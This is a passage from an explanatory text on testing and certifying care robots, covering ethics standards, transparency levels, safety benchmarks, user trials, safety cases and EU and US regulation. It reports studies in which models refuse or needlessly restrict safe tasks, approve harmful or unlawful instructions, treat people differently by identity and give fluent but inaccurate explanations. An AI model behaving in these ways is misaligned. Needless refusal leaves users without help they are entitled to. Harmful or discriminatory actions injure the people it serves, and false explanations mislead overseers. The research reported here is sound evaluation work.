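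The guide also warns that validation can produce different results with different users. A talkative robot may comfort one person and seem patronising to another, so an average satisfaction score might not reflect either person's experience.

None of this leads to a certificate, because manufacturers cannot claim to comply with BS 8611. Its general principle is that a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a person doing the same job. This is a sensible starting point, but the comparison is often awkward. For example, a human carer and a care robot may both see the user undressed, but the robot may also store video of it.

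BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) replaced the first edition, and BSI lists it as current. The revision changed the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the clause on verification and validation to help developers identify ethical risks. It is unclear from BSI's public summaries whether all six methods remain, so developers should check the new clause before relying on the older list.

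### Levels of transparency

A good explanation can reduce both deception and over-reliance. Charisi and colleagues point out that different people need different explanations. A user might want a "Why did you do that?" button, while an accident investigator needs a record of the robot's internal decisions.

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 turns this idea into levels that testers can check. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the levels are roughly these:

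1. The user gets written information with example scenarios.
2. The user gets interactive training material.
3. The robot briefly explains its latest action when the user asks.
4. The robot explains what it would do in a situation that the user describes.
5. The robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

An engineer could test ALMI's robot for level 3 by setting off the smoke alarm, waiting for the emergency call and asking the robot why it called. Two testers should reach the same verdict, because the robot either explains the call immediately or doesn't.

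The standard leaves developers and their customers to decide which level a robot needs. A report that the fridge door is open might need only level 1, while an unexpected emergency call probably needs at least level 3.

People also have to judge whether the explanation is true and whether the user understands it. Charisi and colleagues warn that a complex learned system may weigh so many features that any explanation a person can follow will be partly inaccurate. A robot could therefore reach level 3 with a fluent explanation that has little to do with the real cause. Engineers can catch some false explanations by removing the supposed cause. If the robot says it called because of the smoke alarm, it should not call when the alarm is silent and everything else is the same. Engineers can test users' understanding by asking them to predict what the robot will do next.

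### Comparing a machine with an ethicist

In an ethical Turing test, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Michael and Susan Anderson tried a version of this in 2014 by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions each. The ethicists agreed with the machine's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

A robot can agree with experts and still be wrong. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the late 1970s, about 97% preferred to tell them. A care robot that kept such diagnoses secret would have passed a test based on the first group's preferences and failed one based on the second's.

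The score also depends on which dilemmas the testers choose. If 90 of 100 cases are easy, a machine that gets every hard case wrong can still score 90%. A machine may also match the ethicist's answer for a bad reason, such as always choosing the first option, and then get the next case wrong.

Defenders of the test can fairly reply that any standard for judging ethical choices has to come from people. The test is still useful for finding mistakes, but it gives much weaker grounds for approving a robot. If every ethicist rejects a robot's choice, its developers should at least find out why.

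### Robot constitutions

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. In its benchmark, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV, a model receives a situation and an instruction and must answer whether the instruction is undesirable.

One set of scenarios uses photographs from robots and from people doing everyday tasks. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for the scene. Another set is based on injury reports from American hospitals. People voted on which instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is how often it agrees with these votes.

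The team also tested "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language at the start of a model's prompt. A model can amend its own rules by inventing a case where a rule works badly, adding wording to cover it, and repeating the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The model therefore changed the law to require the least harm.

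These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Ordinary condition | Average of two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after five rounds of amendment | 83.3% | 68.3% |

The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% is the paper's main example of successful amendment, but it overstates the benefit for a robot in normal use. About two thirds of the gain came from a second condition, in which the team told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad while still obeying its constitution, to test how much the rules alone guided it. In the ordinary condition, the amended rules scored only 3.1 percentage points higher than no constitution, and that comparison is uneven because a model without a constitution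 had to answer a vaguer question. Amendment also made Asimov's laws worse.

Sermanet and colleagues argue that people can read and change a constitution, which they cannot do with a neural network's parameters. This is an advantage when the constitution is short. But the best of the 339 they compared, which averaged 84.3%, was about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and few families would check that much text before using a robot at home.

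In live trials, the system flagged cutting a banana as a violation of its rules protecting fragile items, and cutting an egg as a violation of its rules protecting living things. The banana objection is plainly a mistake, but the egg objection is a moral judgement on which people disagree. A vote among raters can only show which view more of them hold.

### From answers to actions

Handling danger safely involves more than recognising it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested several of the steps separately, using a successor called ASIMOV-2.0. Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the team removed cases where the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the answer key more reliable but excludes disputed questions, such as whether to call for help against a user's wishes.

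Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was only 74%. In another test, the models had to look at a picture and point to objects that a robot could handle within its stated limits, such as a maximum weight. Depending on the model, their choices broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

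Newer models still have this difficulty. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to choose the right kind of response (for example, to proceed, refuse, ask a question or call a person), identify the danger and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right kind of response for 72.6% of single images, got the first two parts right for 69.6%, and got all three right for 56.1%. About one in five of the answers that were right on the first two parts therefore did not propose a workable next step.

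An overly cautious robot would cause few accidents, but it would also often fail to complete safe tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or unnecessarily restricted the task in 49.2% of the single-image cases where it was safe to carry out. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, which raised their overall scores, but both models then wrongly restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks that came with a sequence of images.

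A model wrote the reference answers, and robotics experts reviewed them. When three other experts relabelled 320 cases without seeing the answers, their majority view matched the reference more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that specialists agree, but users and carers might have different views on what is helpful and what is overcautious.

These tests score answers, but *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models as they controlled robot arms in simulation and in a laboratory. Harm rates, which included potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%.

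Google DeepMind has also moved towards testing decisions during a task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's software and asks for human help when uncertain. Parada calls the company's new reasoning model its safest yet for robots on tests of following safety limits and detecting people nearby. But Google DeepMind forbids the model's use in healthcare and other safety-critical work in its documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so the developer does not treat good safety scores as sufficient for a care robot.

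### Discrimination and unlawful instructions

A robot can have a good average score and still treat some people worse than others. Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested for this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). They gave language models ordinary robot tasks, such as choosing a facial expression to show someone, and varied the person's description by characteristics such as nationality, religion or disability. If nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the models' answers is evidence of discrimination.

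Models treated people differently based on identity in many cases. For example, they labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. One model proposed that a robot show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews.

Hundt and colleagues also asked models to assess harmful and unlawful instructions. Every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm. Several accepted using a knife to intimidate office workers or photographing people in the shower without their consent. Most accepted taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. This last result may be the most worrying for a care robot, because an instruction to put a walking stick in the cupboard can be mistaken for a request to tidy up.

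The models answered in text, without moving a robot, and better ones have since replaced them. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six newer models four unsafe robot instructions. Four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. This is some evidence of progress on obvious violence, but not on discrimination. To test for discrimination, a developer would have to repeat the paired test on the model inside the robot, preferably while the robot is helping different people with the same task.

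### What user studies can establish

User trials can show whether people understand a robot, whether they like it, and how they behave around it. These findings can conflict, so a questionnaire alone is not enough.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem et al., 2015) tested how a robot's mistakes affect whether people trust it and follow its requests. Forty people each spent a session at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who had seen the mistakes rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked.

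For validation, participants' behaviour matters more than their ratings. A developer who relied on the questionnaire might conclude that users would stop following a faulty robot's advice, which would be a dangerous assumption if the robot also gave medication reminders. But the participants were visitors who may have trusted the researchers to prevent harm. People who live with a robot might become more sceptical or more dependent, and researchers cannot tell which from a single session.

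A study of 40 people also cannot show that serious harm is rare. Even if no participant is harmed, the true rate could still be about 7%. User trials are better for finding common misunderstandings than for estimating the rate of rare injuries.

### Duties to participants and bystanders

Some of these tests work only if the participants don't know that the situation is staged. In a 2016 study, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire emergency, with an alarm and artificial smoke, while participants were in a building with a guide robot. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. People who knew the emergency was staged might have behaved differently.

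Such deception needs a strong justification. Researchers should have an independent ethics committee approve it in advance, let participants stop at any time, and explain the deception afterwards. Even then, a staged fire would be hard to justify with a frail person who might fall while hurrying out. Testers could use an actor instead, but this would give weaker evidence about real users.

Consent needs particular care when participants have a cognitive impairment. One hazard that Menon and colleagues identified is that ALMI's intended users could agree to a camera and forget about it within days. Researchers should therefore ask for consent again during the trial, and treat signs of distress as a wish to stop even if the participant signed a form. They should also plan for the end of the trial, because removing a robot that participants have come to rely on could leave them worse off than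 before the trial.

Bystanders are easier to overlook because they never sign up. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in the road test. Developers cannot ask everyone on a street for consent, so they should first use simulation and closed tracks to make the remaining risk small, and then supervise the machine properly. In a home, they can also tell visitors about the camera before it films them, keep the robot slow when children are present, and let any visitor turn off the recording without needing the owner's permission.

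## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

For most robots sold in the European Union, the manufacturer decides whether the evidence is enough. It assesses the risks, collects the evidence and declares that the robot complies with the law. Only some machines need an outside assessor's approval before sale, though authorities can order a dangerous robot off the market later. Whoever decides has to weigh proofs, simulations and trials, which measure different things and sometimes give conflicting results.

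### When the methods disagree

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, compared evidence about BERT 2's handover task from a probabilistic model checker, a simulator that ran the robot's real control code, and 100 real handovers to ten volunteers. They required a success rate of at least 95% for factory use and 60% for research.

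The first success rates were almost 100% in the model, 80% in simulation and 88% in the real trials. The model's rate was too high partly because its robot could never drop the object. The simulated robot dropped it too often, in about 20% of attempts. The real robot lost its grip only three times when the team had it pick up and carry the object 100 times. The team then gave the simulator more realistic physical properties and adjusted the simulated person's pull until the sensors failed about as often as in the trials, which raised the simulated success rate to 87.8%.

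The model also let its robot keep taking sensor readings for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading hardly mattered. But the team had measured sensor failures per handover, not per reading. They changed the model to take one reading from each sensor, and added grip failures and a software crash. Its answer is then just the product of the success rates for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software:

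(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 88.0%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tuned both the model and the simulator to the trials. Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1, for the three results, but that range shows only how closely the methods agree. By Wilson's method, 88 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a true rate of 80% to 93%. The trials alone are therefore enough to show that the robot meets the research requirement and fails the factory one.

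The disagreements were more useful because they exposed mistakes in both models. The larger number of simulations also revealed a new fault. The control program crashed in one run of 500 because the motion planner didn't respond in time. A fault that rare has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 real trials. Such a delay may never occur on the real robot, but engineers now know that the program cannot handle it.

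The team also checked other requirements, without trying to bring the methods into agreement:

| Requirement | Model checking | 500 simulations | 100 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release the object if the person isn't ready | Proved | 53 relevant tests, all passed | Never arose |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 63 failures | 20 failures in 98 usable tests |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never arose | 90 usable tests, all passed |

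The proof and the simulations both support the claim that the robot never lets go too early, but no method tested what happens when the sensors report that a person is ready and she isn't. The model assumed that this never happens, and the simulator's check used the sensors' own output to decide whether she was ready. The proof and the simulations could therefore agree and both be wrong.

### A small safety case

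A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. A claim states a property of the system, evidence establishes relevant facts, and an argument connects the two. Doubts and objections are called defeaters.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its care robot does not strike a person, meaning that it is never moving when it touches someone. It could divide the claim into four parts:

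| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The control program stops the robot in time if its assumptions hold | A proof about stopping distances | The proof covers the wheels but not the arm |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² on every floor | Braking tests on wet and dry floors | The tyres have worn since the tests |
| The scanner detects people in time | 3,000 trials without a miss | Everyone in the trials was standing |
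| Nobody approaches faster than 1 m/s | Observation of the user at home | Healthy adults often walk at about 1.4 m/s |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a carer walking at 1.4 m/s. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, the scanner trials with standing people don't show whether the scanner detects someone on the floor.

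The manufacturer can answer the objection about walking speed by raising the assumed speed to 1.4 m/s. For the robot in the stopping-distance proof, this increases the safe distance from 1.70 to about 2.14 m. The scanner needs new trials with people sitting and lying down. The manufacturer can keep the arm folded while the robot drives, or restrict the claim to the base. The restricted claim is easier to support, but a family told that the robot "does not strike a person" would reasonably expect that to include the arm.

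If each of four subclaims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish the confidence an argument provides from the confidence a decision requires. Confidence of 96% might be enough for a supervised trial with healthy adults, but hardly enough for selling the robot to thousands of frail people.

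Safeguards can also fail together. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect mines, in which the safety work included an analysis of such dependent failures. The care robot's normal and emergency stops may use the same brakes, so a manufacturer shouldn't count them as two independent protections.

### Updating the argument automatically

A safety case becomes outdated when someone changes the robot without updating the document. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a software plugin that addresses part of this problem. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plugin reruns the model checker and rewrites the argument, with a separate subclaim for each property and its new result.

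Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. The plan also includes monitors that would reopen a claim if the robot violated an assumption during operation, and a procedure for deciding which evidence to renew after an update. So far, they have built only the part used during design. Engineers still have to link results from a second verification tool by hand, and they leave learned components to future work.

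Automatic updating keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but the formulas may be wrong. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its caution mode. The formula requires only that the robot is in that mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second could satisfy this formula. The plugin would copy the result into the safety case, so a person still has to compare each formula with the sentence it is supposed to express.

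### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The same paper says that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases in general for confirmation bias, among other problems. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

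Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but point out that people could raise the same concern about any safety activity. This is fair, because a tester can also choose convenient tests, but it isn't evidence that safety cases work.

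*Assurance 2.0* (2020) takes a more practical approach, requiring developers to search systematically for defeaters and record them. It also introduces the countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. For the care robot, someone would have to argue as convincingly as possible that it will strike a person. They would probably think of the running grandchild sooner than someone trying to finish the original case.

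This should help, but the search for defeaters can be biased too. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), the search can become superficial without a systematic process, partly because reviewers differ in expertise. A countercase is more credible if its author gains nothing from the sale of the robot and can run new tests.

### What the standards demand

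ISO standards specify what to assess and how to reduce risks, but companies do not have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots. Its first part is for manufacturers and its second is for integrators, the companies that install a robot and its tools in a workplace. The current edition applies the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot. An arm that is safe next to a worker when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The integrator therefore has to assess the finished installation, even if the manufacturer has already assessed the arm.

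ISO 13482:2014 is for manufacturers of personal care robots, including mobile servants such as the one in the ALMI project. It requires them to assess the hazards, reduce the risks, and verify and validate the protective measures. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly, so a buyer should check which edition a manufacturer's claim refers to.

ISO 25785-1, planned for 2028, covers industrial robots that fall if they lose power, so it won't set requirements for a humanoid in someone's home. Ethical guides such as BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 don't set them either.

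### The law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, keep technical documentation and declare that each product meets the essential safety requirements. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

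Most robot manufacturers can do this assessment themselves. Outside assessment is compulsory if a system that ensures a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a robot that relies on a neural network to detect people and keeps training that network in the home. It is less clear whether the phrase includes a network that stops learning before sale. A manufacturer can avoid the question by using a conventional scanner and fixed software for every safety function, and a neural network only to choose tasks and movements.

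That design makes collisions easier to prevent, but the neural network can still cause harm by having the robot bring the user food she is allergic to. The scanner cannot detect that mistake.

The EU's AI Act originally set requirements for machinery with high-risk AI on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026 according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, removed most of this overlap. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. In principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

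Some robots will still have duties under the AI Act itself:

| Robot or function | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, including most care robots | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Function that infers emotions from the user's face | AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a robot sold as a medical device | AI Act, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
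| High-risk AI in machinery | Requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The function that Menon and colleagues examined, which offers a video call when the user looks lonely, could well count as emotion recognition. A manufacturer may therefore have more duties under the AI Act for it than for the software that drives the robot around the user.

### The United States

The United States has no general system for approving robots before sale. The workplace safety regulator has no standard specifically for robots, although employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Companies commonly follow a national version of ISO 10218. The manufacturer of a home robot must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. People injured by robots can also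 sue.

A manufacturer in the United States can therefore sell a new kind of home robot sooner, but some evidence about its safety may appear only after the robot has injured someone. Most European manufacturers also assess their own robots, which narrows the contrast with the EU. Medical robots are an exception in the US because many need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale.

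### Acceptable to whom?

Evidence can show how large a risk is, but someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable. Leveson (2016) notes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that certification systems differ greatly in how people make this decision and what evidence they require.

The same risk can look very different to a household and a regulator. Suppose a care robot strikes someone once in 10 million trips. A household whose robot makes 20 trips a day would expect one strike in about 1,370 years. A regulator overseeing 100,000 such households would expect one about every five days.

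Manufacturers know the most about their robots, but they profit from sales. Outside assessors know more about safety than most buyers, but the manufacturer usually pays them. Users can accept a risk to themselves in return for the robot's help, but they can't accept it on behalf of a visiting child, who shares the danger and gets little of the benefit. This is a good reason for public authorities to set the limit on injuries to others and leave users more freedom over risks to themselves, such as a robot that sometimes ruins a meal.

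Some industries already give a regulator a larger role. On a British nuclear site, the operator prepares the safety case and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses it. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite joint principles from British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators, who call for stronger assurance as a system's autonomy and the possible consequences increase. This principle supports closer scrutiny of a robot that lifts a frail person out of bed than of a vacuum cleaner, since detailed review of every vacuum cleaner would be excessive.

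### Certifying a robot that changes

Certification works best when every robot sold matches the one the assessor examined. But a manufacturer can replace a robot's policy overnight, and even retraining the policy on the same data can change how the robot behaves, as Cowling found with SmolVLA.

The Machinery Regulation covers "substantial modifications" after sale, including changes to software. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. But a manufacturer can plan an update without being able to foresee what the retrained policy will do.

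According to the European Union, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's new rules apply can generally keep selling identical units without meeting those rules. A significant design change ends this exemption, so the manufacturer of a medical care robot would have a reason to delay a major improvement, even one that made the robot safer.

Collecting new evidence after every update can take too long. To support a limit of one strike in 10 million trips, a new version needs about 30 million trips without a strike. The 100,000 robots in the example would take 15 days to make those trips, and every household would be exposed to the new version during that time. If the manufacturer first updated only 1,000 robots, they would make 300,000 trips in 15 days. Even if none of those trips led to a strike, they would support a limit of only one strike in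 100,000 trips. A gradual release can therefore reveal a serious deterioration early, but it can't quickly confirm that a very low risk has stayed low.

A better approach is to keep the safety functions fixed and change only the policy. The stopping-distance proof holds for any policy that the verified controller can override, so it remains valid after an update. The manufacturer still has to check whether the new policy affects other parts of the safety case, for example by moving the arm while the robot is driving.

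Each new policy needs testing for harms that the fixed functions can't prevent. The FDA already lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. A similar plan for a care robot might allow updates to the way it grasps packets, provided each version completes the same 300 trials without bringing the wrong food. The resulting limit of about 1% on the error rate could be acceptable if the user dislikes the wrong food, but not if she is severely allergic to it.
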